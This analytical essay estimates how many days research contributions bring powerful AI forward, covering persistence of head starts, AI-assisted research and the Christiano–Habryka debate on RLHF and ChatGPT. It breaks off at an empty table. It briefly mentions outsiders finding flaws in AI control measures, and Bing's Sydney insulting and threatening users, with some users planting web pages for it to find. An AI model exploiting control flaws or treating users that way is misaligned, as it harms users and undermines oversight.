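Defenders of the plan answer that AI companies already train models so hard for general abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, that outsiders can add almost nothing there, but that outsiders can do much more for abilities the companies neglect. One defender imagines being among the last speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, and wanting language models to debate ethics in it. A single person could make models far better at this, but could not make them noticeably better at debating ethics in English.

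Critics doubt that anyone can keep the benefits so narrow. Models are weak at messy problems with no answer key, which holds back both AI research and alignment research, so reducing that weakness for one would help the other. Critics also see a tension in the defence, which holds that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because companies have ignored it, and that general capability is hard to improve because companies have already made the easy gains. These claims can't both be true if conceptual reasoning and general capability overlap heavily. The critics' best example is the instruction "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get better answers but helped to inspire today's reasoning models.

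The defenders reply by distinguishing datasets from techniques. A collection of well-judged philosophical arguments probably does little to improve a model's programming, and capability researchers often tell one defender that such a dataset is too far from the tasks their models will do. A new training technique is likely to carry over to other subjects, but if it is generally useful, many other people, or a later AI model, would soon have found it.

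The estimate therefore has to include both transfer and replacement, and work that transfers well tends to be more likely to be replaced. Suppose a general technique transfers fully to frontier capability but has a 5% chance of still being missing at the arrival date, while a philosophy dataset has a 90% chance of still being missing but transfers only 2% of its benefit. The technique keeps 5% of its value and the dataset 1.8%, so neither has much effect on timelines. An idea that companies have neglected and that turns out to matter for AI research could keep half its value or more. Chain-of-thought prompting was once such an idea. Unusual research is less likely to produce anything useful to a frontier company, but when it does, the company probably wasn't already developing something similar.

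I find the defenders more convincing on datasets and the critics more convincing on techniques that nobody else is exploring. The defenders themselves worry that outsiders could have a large effect on neglected, dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to keep an AI under control. That might make AI riskier without bringing any milestone forward, so an estimate of how many days a contribution speeds up timelines would not include this risk.

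Every frontier developer already works on reliability, which suggests that one of them would soon have found the example team's method. The team would have more reason to expect a lasting effect if its method relied on an approach that those developers had considered and dismissed.

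## Does a head start last until powerful AI arrives?

A contribution that puts AI a day ahead of its old path may bring powerful AI forward by much less than a day, because the field may be making the same amount of progress in less time by then. The fraction of the head start that remains, called persistence (f), depends mostly on what drives AI progress, and two simple cases set its limits.

### Two simple cases

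Suppose first that the speed of progress depends only on how good AI already is. Of two otherwise identical worlds, one gets a gain today that lifts its AI to the level the other will reach tomorrow. The first world then stays exactly one day ahead, and reaches every milestone a day early whether it is a month or twenty years away, so f is 1.

Now suppose that progress comes from research effort, and that this effort grows for reasons unrelated to how good AI is, such as more graduates entering the field and more chip factories opening. The milestone requires a fixed total of useful research, and the field currently does 10 units a day.

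1. A team contributes 10 extra units, which puts the field one day ahead.
2. The total doesn't change, so the field has 10 fewer units left to do before it reaches the milestone.
3. The field saves those units at the end, when it works faster. If it then does 21 units a day, 10 units take a little less than half a day.

Persistence is therefore the speed of useful research now divided by its speed at arrival. In the idea production function, useful research is proportional to research input raised to the power λ, which gives:

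f = (research input now ÷ research input at arrival)^λ

If research input grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year (about 65% a year) and the milestone is three years away, input grows by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. With a λ of 0.5, useful research speeds up by a factor of √4.5, or about 2.1, so about 1/2.1, or 47%, of the head start remains.

| Growth of research input (λ = 0.5) | Arrival in 1 year | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 10 years |
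|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65-fold a year | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 3-fold a year | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| 10-fold a year | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.00001 |

OpenAI's combined staff and compute grew about threefold a year after late 2022, if compute gets two thirds of the weight and staff one third. The whole field probably grew more slowly than one of its leading companies, so the first two rows are more plausible for growth in staff and compute.

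A head start in software progress shrinks over time, however quickly ideas get harder to find. If ideas stay equally easy to find, extra input speeds up progress, so a fixed gain in efficiency is worth fewer days. If they get harder to find just fast enough to keep progress steady, the gain itself shrinks, because a field that is further along has fewer easy ideas left and advances slightly more slowly than it otherwise would. A 1% gain keeps AI 1.6 days ahead forever only if the gain doesn't change the later trend.

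The loss can be smaller when some progress comes from hardware. Suppose that ideas stay equally easy to find and that half of today's progress comes from hardware growing at a constant rate. When software progress becomes 2.1 times as fast, total progress becomes only 1.56 times as fast, so f is 0.64 instead of 0.47.

In practice, progress depends both on outside inputs and on how good AI already is, so a head start shrinks only as much as progress would have sped up with AI stuck at its present level. Suppose research input is 20 times larger when powerful AI arrives, with a factor of 4.5 from new staff and chips and another 4.5 from better AI doing research. Then f is still 0.47. The second factor doesn't shrink the head start, because the world with the head start gets better AI sooner and so speeds up sooner. Putting the whole 20-fold growth into the formula would give 0.22, which is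 far too low.

### Are delays made up later?

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) argues that holding back a useful technique would achieve less than it seems to. Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, describes two ways in which AI progress could later make up the lost time. Without the technique, people would keep underestimating AI, then rush when they discovered their mistake. And developers who had spent little on training could raise their spending quickly once they decided to. Christiano also thinks that safety researchers learn most from systems that are close to being dangerous, and concludes that these effects together would cancel most of the benefit of a delay. This conclusion is about benefits as well as dates, so it doesn't provide a value for f.

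In the formula, the delayed field makes up time mainly because research is faster everywhere by then. Christiano's account of the rebound adds that the field has unspent money and unused opportunities to draw on, so it can move faster than it would have without the delay, which lowers f further.

OpenAI's recent history may contain a rebound of this kind. gw cites as evidence for a pretraining backlog that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra's pretrained model followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI could have fitted in a few overlapping runs using the computing power it had built up. If this is right, it hardly mattered whether OpenAI had a particular pretraining technique in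 2024 or 2025, because the technique would have waited for the same run either way.

Companies can also make up for a delay in one part of their work by doing more of another. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that if pretraining were limited, laboratories would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

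The main objection to this picture is that early gains can attract money, and money compounds. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano replied that ChatGPT closed a gap between what people believed about language models and what the models could do, and that the gap would have closed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so on Christiano's view ChatGPT brought investment forward by a few months, and most of the $10 billion was not extra.

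Compounding doesn't by itself push f above 1. If investors respond to how good AI is, a contribution that puts AI a day ahead also brings investment forward by a day, and the lead stays the same. For the lead to grow, a contribution has to move investment further ahead than it moves the technology. A striking product might do this if it made investors act months early while improving the underlying model very little. A typical paper puts the algorithms slightly ahead but leaves chip factories, power stations and hiring where they were, so part of the lead disappears while they hold up progress.

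A head start can also grow because a technique works better at larger scales. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. The second gain saves more than 14 times as many days as the first. An estimate can account for this in either the measured gain or f, but not in both.

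### AI systems as research labour

AI systems now help propose ideas, write code for experiments, monitor training runs and analyse results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI in this work, from suggesting hypotheses to running whole research teams.

The amount of AI labour depends on how many copies a company can run and how good each copy is. Growth in chips allows more copies even if AI itself stops improving, so it lowers f. Better copies come from AI progress, so they make further progress depend more on the level already reached, which moves f towards 1.

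Cotra estimates how much labour AI must already supply at Anthropic if it has doubled the pace of progress there. The calculation assumes that growth in training compute did not speed up, so software progress must be two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must have grown four to nine times, the square of that speed-up. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so sustaining it takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Thomas Kwa drew a more modest conclusion in a July 2026 piece listed among METR's *Notes*. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, and Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone make individual researchers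 there more than twice as productive.

With a labour elasticity of 0.4, ten times as much labour makes software progress about 2.5 times as fast. An earlier head start in software, measured in days, could then shrink by up to 60% if all the extra labour came from running the same model on more chips, but it wouldn't shrink if all the extra labour came from better models.

If AI lets each of the 10,000 frontier researchers do the work of ten and the five-person team has no AI help, the team's share of effort falls from 0.05% to 0.005%. Public models would give the team some of the same help, so its share would probably fall by less.

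METR's assessment of Anthropic offers a rough way to separate the causes. METR put the pace of progress at about twice its historical rate and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8). The remaining 20% is a factor of 1.15. If the AI part came entirely from better models, the acceleration would have reduced the value of an older head start by only about 13%, in addition to the ordinary loss from hiring and new chips. If the AI part came entirely from outside, the reduction would have been 50%.

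The 80% figure only weakly supports a high f, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The doubling is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up this year, while Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

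*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests an explanation for Anthropic's speedup that doesn't require AI labour. OpenAI's rate of improvement on a public capability index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. In that case, the doubling would have happened on about the same date whether or not AI had been slightly better beforehand, and a head start Anthropic gained before the doubling would be worth about half as many days afterward.

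### When AI does all the research

Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* works out how much faster software would improve once AI has taken over AI research, assuming that compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate and that progress does not become self-sustaining. Part of the speed-up comes from faster growth in the research workforce. Today the workforce grows as fast as companies hire people, but after automation it grows at a rate of γ × gC, where gC is the growth rate of compute and γ measures how strongly extra training compute raises an automated researcher's productivity. How much this faster growth helps depends on labour's share of software research.

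The other part is feedback. Better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Davidson multiplies the pace by 1 ÷ (1 − r), where r is the strength of the feedback. If r is 0.5, each improvement leads to another half as large, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total is twice the original. Davidson's quick best guess is that both parts together make software progress 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress, overall AI progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast.

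Workforce growth that comes from new chips reduces a head start, just as hiring does. Growth from feedback does not, because AI that is a day ahead goes through every round of improvement a day earlier. If r is above 1, AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more chips, and almost all of the head start that exists at that point will last. Being a day ahead may then mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now.

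*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research judgement, tests one ability that such feedback requires. AI models design a series of experiments on eight open-ended problems and draw conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. The score measures how much compute a model saves, so a model that matches the best human expert's result with half the experimental compute gets a multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt.

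The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A year at the new rate would make experimental compute go 16 times as far. With a λ of 0.8 and half of the weight on compute, software progress would become three times as fast, and because the gain would come from AI itself, it would not reduce f. But Sherburn found that the models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures can diverge because results usually improve slowly with extra compute, so a slightly better score can correspond to a large saving in compute. A year at the slower rate would make software progress only about a quarter faster, so it is unsafe to base a forecast on the three-month figure alone.

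### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

The sharpest change of pace is in OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pachocki published the loss of 13 models on text from OpenAI's own code that they had not seen. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the record and found that the decline became 7.1 times steeper in February 2026. They left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit.

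Suppose a technique introduced in 2025 lowered loss by 0.002. That improvement equals 33 days of progress at OpenAI's old pace, or 4.7 days at its new one.

How much of the 33-day head start survives depends on why loss began to fall faster. On gw's account, it was because OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems. If the technique did not affect the date of that fix, the gap in loss stays at 0.002 and the head start shrinks to 4.7 days, so f is about one seventh. If loss instead began to fall faster because models had become good enough to help with the research, the technique also brought that moment forward by 33 days. The head start is then still 33 days, so f is 1, and the gap in loss has grown to 0.014.

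gw's explanation fits the timing better, but it need not hold for long. Pachocki thinks a burst of new pretraining methods could come as early as 2027, and Lorica adds that AI would contribute to those discoveries.

The figure of one seventh also applies only to loss. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Broad capability indices also don't show the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss record. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's proposed explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. The acceleration may also look too large if OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models split text, which Mowshowitz places between GPT-4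 and GPT-4o. The newer models split text into larger pieces, which are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress.

### The arrival date and a working value

Whether a head start lasts also depends on how soon the milestone arrives, since a closer date leaves less time for outside inputs to grow. The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, predicts when effective compute will reach the level needed for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version set that level from METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method they prefer, based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes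 to double, then extend the trend until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. They subtract one because an uplift of one means AI gives no help, so one doubling of the benefit takes uplift from 3 to 5.

The group's forecast dates have moved earlier during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November, METR's assessment put AI's effect on the pace five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. After that, all the forecasters in the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless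 companies or governments deliberately slow down.

If research input grows 1.65-fold a year, f is 0.47 when the milestone is three years away and 0.78 when it is one year away. With threefold growth, the values are 0.19 and 0.58. For work done now, 0.5 is a reasonable middle estimate, with 0.2 as the low estimate and 0.9 as the high one. The high estimate suits someone who thinks that AI's own improvement will drive most of the remaining acceleration.

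For the five-person team, an f of 0.5 cuts the labour route's 32 minutes to 16, before the deduction for hardware. It cuts the technique route's expected head start from five hours to two and a half, before any deduction for rediscovery. If the milestone arrives in 2027, more of the head start will survive, but a frontier developer will have only months to find the method, test it and put it into a model.

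## How were the published estimates of days and weeks reached?

Published speed-up figures are much larger than the example team's 16 minutes, partly because they describe much larger contributions. They range from a few days for one researcher's work over four years to almost four months for ChatGPT. The best-documented estimates come from Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and the comments under it, most of them from early 2023. Nobody there wrote out a full calculation, but Christiano and Oliver Habryka gave enough of their inputs to show why their answers differ.

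### A few days for four years of research

Christiano worked full-time at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He first helped show that people's ratings could train an AI system at a practical cost. An early attempt with language models in 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving's team finished a first version for language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products.

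In a footnote added long after he published the essay, Christiano guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought he was among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, but not in the top ten. He included the effect of his part in training early language models. In the comments, he said that safety researchers' involvement in that training was a stronger argument against his work than anything about RLHF.

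His two figures agree. The years 2017 to 2020 contain 1,461 days, and 0.3% of that is 4.4 days. If "a few tenths" means 0.2% to 0.5%, the result is 2.9 to 7.3 days.

Christiano's percentage measures AI progress, not labour, so it already includes his share of effort, the relevance of his work, the labour elasticity and the software fraction. The only factor left is persistence, and the figures match only if it is 1, meaning that the whole head start lasts until the milestone. That is a high value for work done so long before the milestone. In the simple model from the previous section, research input that grows 1.65-fold a year is about 150 times larger after ten years. With a λ of 0.5, useful research is then about 12 times as fast (√150), so only 8% of a head start remains, which would cut 4.4 days to less than nine hours.

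The percentage also implies that Christiano was unusually productive. With a labour elasticity of 0.4 and software responsible for half of AI progress, a 0.3% speed-up requires 1.5% more labour. If 2,000 people were doing relevant work at the time (an invented number), Christiano did as much as 30 average researchers. This is believable for someone whose method became standard, but he made the guess when he already knew the method had succeeded. Anyone estimating the effect of the same job in 2017 would have had to account for the likelihood that the method would fail.

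In the body of the essay, Christiano argues that safety research should usually contribute little to capabilities because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they are not trying to accelerate it, and extra people add less when many are already working. These reasons correspond to a small share of effort, low relevance and a labour elasticity below one. He accepts that the argument could fail in particular cases, and his critics thought RLHF was one.

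### From $10 billion to weeks

Habryka's estimate of ChatGPT's effect started from his guess of $10 billion in extra AI investment, which Christiano at first called unreasonable. Comparing their figures for total AI investment resolved much of the disagreement. Habryka put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. Christiano had not realised he was defining investment so broadly. On that definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept.

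Christiano guessed that 2–5% more total investment would bring human-level AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He listed what the answer depends on, including how fast investment was already growing, how quickly returns diminish and how much skilled people matter, but gave no formula.

Simple arithmetic gives similar numbers. If progress sped up in proportion to investment, one year with 2–5% more investment would gain 7 to 18 days. For 5% more investment to gain less than a week in a year, each 1% has to speed up progress by less than 0.4%. If each 1% speeds up progress by only 0.2%, then 2–5% more investment speeds it up by 0.4–1%, and it takes about four or five years to gain one to two weeks.

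Christiano preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. If AI investment doubles every year, raising it by 2–5% puts it 10 to 26 days ahead of schedule. An estimate of one to two weeks is a little over half of that, which is reasonable if AI progress depends on more than money.

The $200–500 billion range is doubtful. One commenter calculated that if four big technology companies invested $50 billion each, each could pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, at a time when each company's whole workforce was roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in total. An extra $10 billion would then be a 20% increase and would speed up timelines more, but it would also be harder to believe that one product had caused it.

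Taking everything into account, Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks. Habryka's figure was 8 to 16 weeks, for three reasons:

- He thought much of the new money would go directly towards general AI, and multiplied its effect by three to five. This rested on an older guess, which he described as random, that a dollar spent on AI applications accelerates timelines a tenth as much as a dollar spent on general AI.
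- He saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.
- He expected the extra investment to raise the total, and not just to displace other spending.

Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, which closes about two thirds of the gap between the two men's ranges on a multiplicative scale. The multiplier is a reasonable correction because Habryka's total included much spending with little connection to general AI. A multiplier of three to five implies that general AI received between 11% and 26% of the total, assuming that a dollar spent on applications counts for a tenth as much as one spent on general AI and that all of the $10 billion went to general AI.

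The rest of the gap is harder to justify. To explain it alone, the small chance of a huge effect would have to add five or six weeks to the average. A 10% chance would be enough only if that effect were a speed-up of more than a year. But if Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have alerted investors anyway, ChatGPT moved their reaction forward by at most the 15 weeks between the two releases. Habryka's upper figure is slightly longer than that, even before allowing for the work companies would have done in the meantime.

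Some critics of AI companies hold that releasing a product several months early brings powerful AI forward by at least as many months, because investment, talent and demand for chips all arrive sooner and build on one another. The reply is that the leading companies already had enough money to work at close to full speed in the months before GPT-4, and that GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and earned as much without ChatGPT. The disagreement depends on whether investors respond mainly to publicity, as the critics assume, or to what AI can do. Both probably mattered, so the speed-up was probably shorter than 15 weeks.

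Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when an analysts' report suggested that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. The report is good evidence of public interest, but it doesn't help much in estimating what investors would have done without ChatGPT when GPT-4 appeared in March 2023.

### How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF?

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT sped up timelines by 8 to 16 weeks, and he attributed at least half of that, or 4 to 8 weeks, to RLHF. Christiano, who co-invented RLHF, thought that his own work had sped up timelines by a few days. He believed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good conversations.

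Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for much longer without causing as much excitement. Christiano answered that OpenAI's underlying models had improved considerably in between. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, and OpenAI had designed it as an assistant for the public, while earlier models were mainly for software developers.

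Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison between RLHF, which was used to train text-davinci-003, and supervised fine-tuning, which was used to train text-davinci-002, partly on the model's own answers that reviewers had rated highest. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. One commenter had run small Turing tests with text-davinci-002 and found the results unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better at conversation on the day it came out.

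OpenAI may also have changed the data or other parts of the training, so the difference between the two models may not come from RLHF alone. Some researchers would also count training on highly rated answers as a form of RLHF. In that case, the comparison is between two forms of RLHF, and it cannot show what would have happened if nobody had developed training on people's ratings.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the best available alternative to RLHF. Relying on that guess, Habryka concluded that RLHF had made chatbots commercially viable, since the alternative had produced one that no company could sell.

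Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Unlike ChatGPT, Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, Sydney would still fail far worse than ChatGPT.

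Sydney is weak evidence, since it is a single product and the account of its training was a guess, but it shows a gap in Christiano's argument. Tests on ordinary questions measure the quality of a model's typical answers, while a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst ones. RLHF could therefore matter a great deal commercially even if it improves typical answers only slightly.

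The two also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano said someone certainly would have, sooner or later. He thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka did not count Schulman as independent, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued strongly that it would speed up commercial AI. As evidence, Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano. The only RLHF team he knew of outside OpenAI was at Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI.

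Habryka's standard is the right one for judging independence, but it is hard to meet. OpenAI's results were already public when other companies started RLHF teams, so nobody can tell whether those companies would have started them without seeing the results. Christiano attributed the disagreement to a general difference in outlook: he gives more weight to fundamentals, and Habryka gives more to chance.

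### Can so many effects be this large?

Christiano had another objection to the $10 billion figure. AI investment also depended on OpenAI's existence, the invention of the Transformer, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the release of GPT-3. He thought that if each of these had an effect as large as the one Habryka attributed to ChatGPT, their total would far exceed the variation they were supposed to explain.

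One reply is that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total. Suppose two people found a company that neither would have founded alone. If either had not taken part, the company wouldn't exist, so each founder's counterfactual effect is the company's full value, and the two effects add up to twice that value. Similarly, extra investment at Google might have required both the original RLHF research and leaders who were ready to respond to it.

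Christiano himself supplied a second reply. Variances add up, but effect sizes do not. Imagine 100 independent events, each of which raises or lowers AI investment by $10 billion. If they all went the same way, investment would move by $1,000 billion. Usually the rises and falls mostly cancel, and the total ends up about $100 billion from its average. The variance, which is the square of that typical distance, is the sum of the events' own variances:

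100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)²

So a hundred events can each have a $10 billion effect even if total investment typically varies by only $100 billion.

This makes Habryka's claim more modest than he had thought. He had guessed that investment varies by about 50%, or $100–250 billion, from year to year, and that products such as ChatGPT explain half of the variance. He treated half of the variance as half of the dollars, and concluded that ChatGPT had to account for 8–20% of the products' share. But variance is measured in squared dollars, so a $10 billion effect accounts for only 0.3–2% of that share.

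That removes Christiano's objection to the size of the figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT had such an effect. The calculation also assumes that the events were independent, when they were closely linked. ChatGPT, for example, could not have existed without the Transformer or OpenAI. Crediting every famous event with adding $10 billion also leaves out the disappointments that offset those gains. A hundred such additions would come to twice Habryka's highest figure for all AI investment in 2023.

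Individual speed-ups in days can't be added up to get the total speed-up. If a method needs both one team's idea and another group's software, and brings AI forward by two days, then each contribution has a counterfactual speed-up of two days, but the two together also have a speed-up of only two days. If two teams finish the same method at once, each has a counterfactual speed-up of zero, even though AI would have arrived later if neither had done the work.

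### Estimates for other kinds of work

Few people have put numbers on anything else. In a debate over whether safety researchers should publish interpretability work (research into how neural networks function), one participant guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capability progress by about 10%. A 10% change lasting a year amounts to about 36 days, but that figure covers a whole community's behaviour. Spread evenly over 500 papers (again an invented number), it comes to less than two hours per paper.

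The opponent of caution in that argument held that almost no individual substantially affects capabilities, least of all by accident. Supporters of caution pointed out that machine-learning courses often assign interpretability articles, so the articles probably help engineers. The opponent offered to bet at even odds that if good engineers named the ten most useful things to read, no article by Chris Olah, the best-known interpretability researcher, would make the final list. A survey could settle that bet, but it wouldn't show by how many days the articles speed up AI timelines.

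Another exchange was about safety-minded people founding AI companies to earn money for their cause. A supporter thought a startup worth $10 billion would probably bring powerful AI forward by a few weeks at most. A critic answered that it could be months or years, because a company that builds good tools for language models makes AI dangerous at a lower level of ability. That changes the milestone as well as the date, so the two were partly estimating different things.

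More recent work discusses the problem without giving figures. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes the effect of "peripheral" applications, such as automated negotiation tools, as "likely to be very small". These tools can attract investment to AI, which shortens timelines, or draw talented people away from other AI work, which lengthens them. Tools that automate research are an exception, because automating one field may help automate another.

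Christiano's conversion gives a rough idea of what "very small" might mean. If $10 billion sped up AI by one to two weeks in 2023, then $100 million sped it up by about two to three hours. If a negotiation startup attracted that much new money to AI but also hired five people away from frontier research for a year, the hiring would nearly cancel the speedup from the money. It would delay AI by a little under two hours, assuming the earlier field of 10,000 people and elasticity of 0.4, before deductions for hardware and persistence.

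Forethought's 2024 essay on AI for epistemics, meaning tools that help people find out what is true, advises against working on better methods for training models on artificial data, because capability researchers are likely to develop them anyway. The methods would help with some forecasting experiments, but would also be very useful for capabilities. The later article *AI for AI for Epistemics* names two main risks of rapid progress in epistemic tools. The tools might steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing, or people might come to depend on tools that don't deserve their trust. That article doesn't estimate the effect on timelines.

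According to Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, a benchmark would accelerate progress because its automatic score lets a model learn quickly by trial and error and gives developers a target. Their figures of weeks to years are for how much sooner a single application would arrive, so an estimator can't reuse them for AI as a whole. For example, a benchmark could make negotiation tools arrive a year early while barely changing when AI can do research by itself.

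Firms that sell training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, should have a larger effect for their size, because customers pay them to improve models. Mechanize, one such startup, says it wants its environments, benchmarks and data to enable the full automation of the economy. Some environments are sold as safety work, such as one that teaches a model to look things up on Wikipedia so that it invents fewer facts, but critics think even these mostly make models more capable. A limited search found no estimate in days for any such firm or any benchmark maker, though some may exist.

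The closest thing is a forecast for the whole sector. In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Ryan Greenblatt mostly dismissed the idea that better environments would push AI progress above its existing trend, because that trend already consists of a series of new advances. The firms could still have an effect, because if steady progress depends on a supply of new advances, removing one could push progress below the trend.

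People also make decisions about whole companies without estimating how much those companies speed up timelines. When explaining the move to Anthropic in November 2025, Carlsmith counted accelerating timelines among the company's harms and judged that its benefits were larger, but didn't say how many days or months of acceleration that judgement assumed.

| Who | When | Contribution | Speed-up | Method |
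|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Footnote added after January 2023 | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | Guessed percentage of AI progress |
| Christiano | Early 2023 | 2–5% more AI investment | 1–2 weeks, or under a week if for one year only | Judgement of how progress responds to money |
| Christiano | Early 2023 | Release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Overall judgement |
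| Habryka | Early 2023 | ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | $10 billion of investment, a multiplier of 3–5 and a small chance of a huge effect |
| A supporter of AI startups | – | A startup worth $10 billion | A few weeks at most | Judgement |
| A participant in the interpretability argument | – | Norms about publishing | About 10% change in the speed of progress | Judgement |
| Forethought | March 2025 | Peripheral AI tools | "Very small" | Reasoning about investment and talent |

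Every entry is somebody's judgement, not a measurement or the output of a fitted model. Four of the seven come from two people in the same discussion who had read each other's arguments, so these four are not independent. None of the numerical estimates dates from 2025 or 2026. The older ones are a poor guide to similar work today, because $10 billion is now a much smaller fraction of AI investment and the field has many more researchers than in 2017.

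## How far does the answer move when the assumptions move?

The labour route has brought the estimate for the five-person team's year down to 16 minutes, with only the software fraction (w) still to apply. To calculate w, an estimator divides the logarithm of yearly software growth by the logarithm of yearly growth in effective compute. If hardware grows fivefold a year and software 4.5-fold, w is ln 4.5 ÷ (ln 4.5 + ln 5), or 0.48. Software growth of 2.1-fold would make it 0.32, and growth of 60-fold would make it 0.72. With w at one half, the full calculation is:

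365 days × 0.0005 (s) × 0.3 (q) × 0.4 (e) × 0.5 (w) × 0.5 (f) = 0.0055 days, or about 8 minutes

Every input is illustrative, a guess or a judgement from the middle of a wide range.

The technique route starts from the team's method, which would be worth 2.1 days if the leading developer used it. The other inputs are a 10% chance of adoption, a 5% chance that nobody else finds an equivalent before a milestone three years away, and a persistence of one half. They are just as illustrative:

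2.1 days × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0053 days, or about 8 minutes

The two routes agree only because of the inputs chosen, so the agreement doesn't confirm either of them. If others would need three years on average to find the method, instead of one, the 5% becomes 37% and the technique route gives 56 minutes. It gives about 65 minutes if others would need a year but would spend the field's average effort on rediscovery, because the team's method then saves them a lot of work. A gap like that would be worth investigating, because either the team got far more out of its year than average researchers would, or the estimator is too optimistic about adoption.

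### Changing the inputs

The table changes one input of the labour route at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Low value | High value | Speed-up at low value | Speed-up at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
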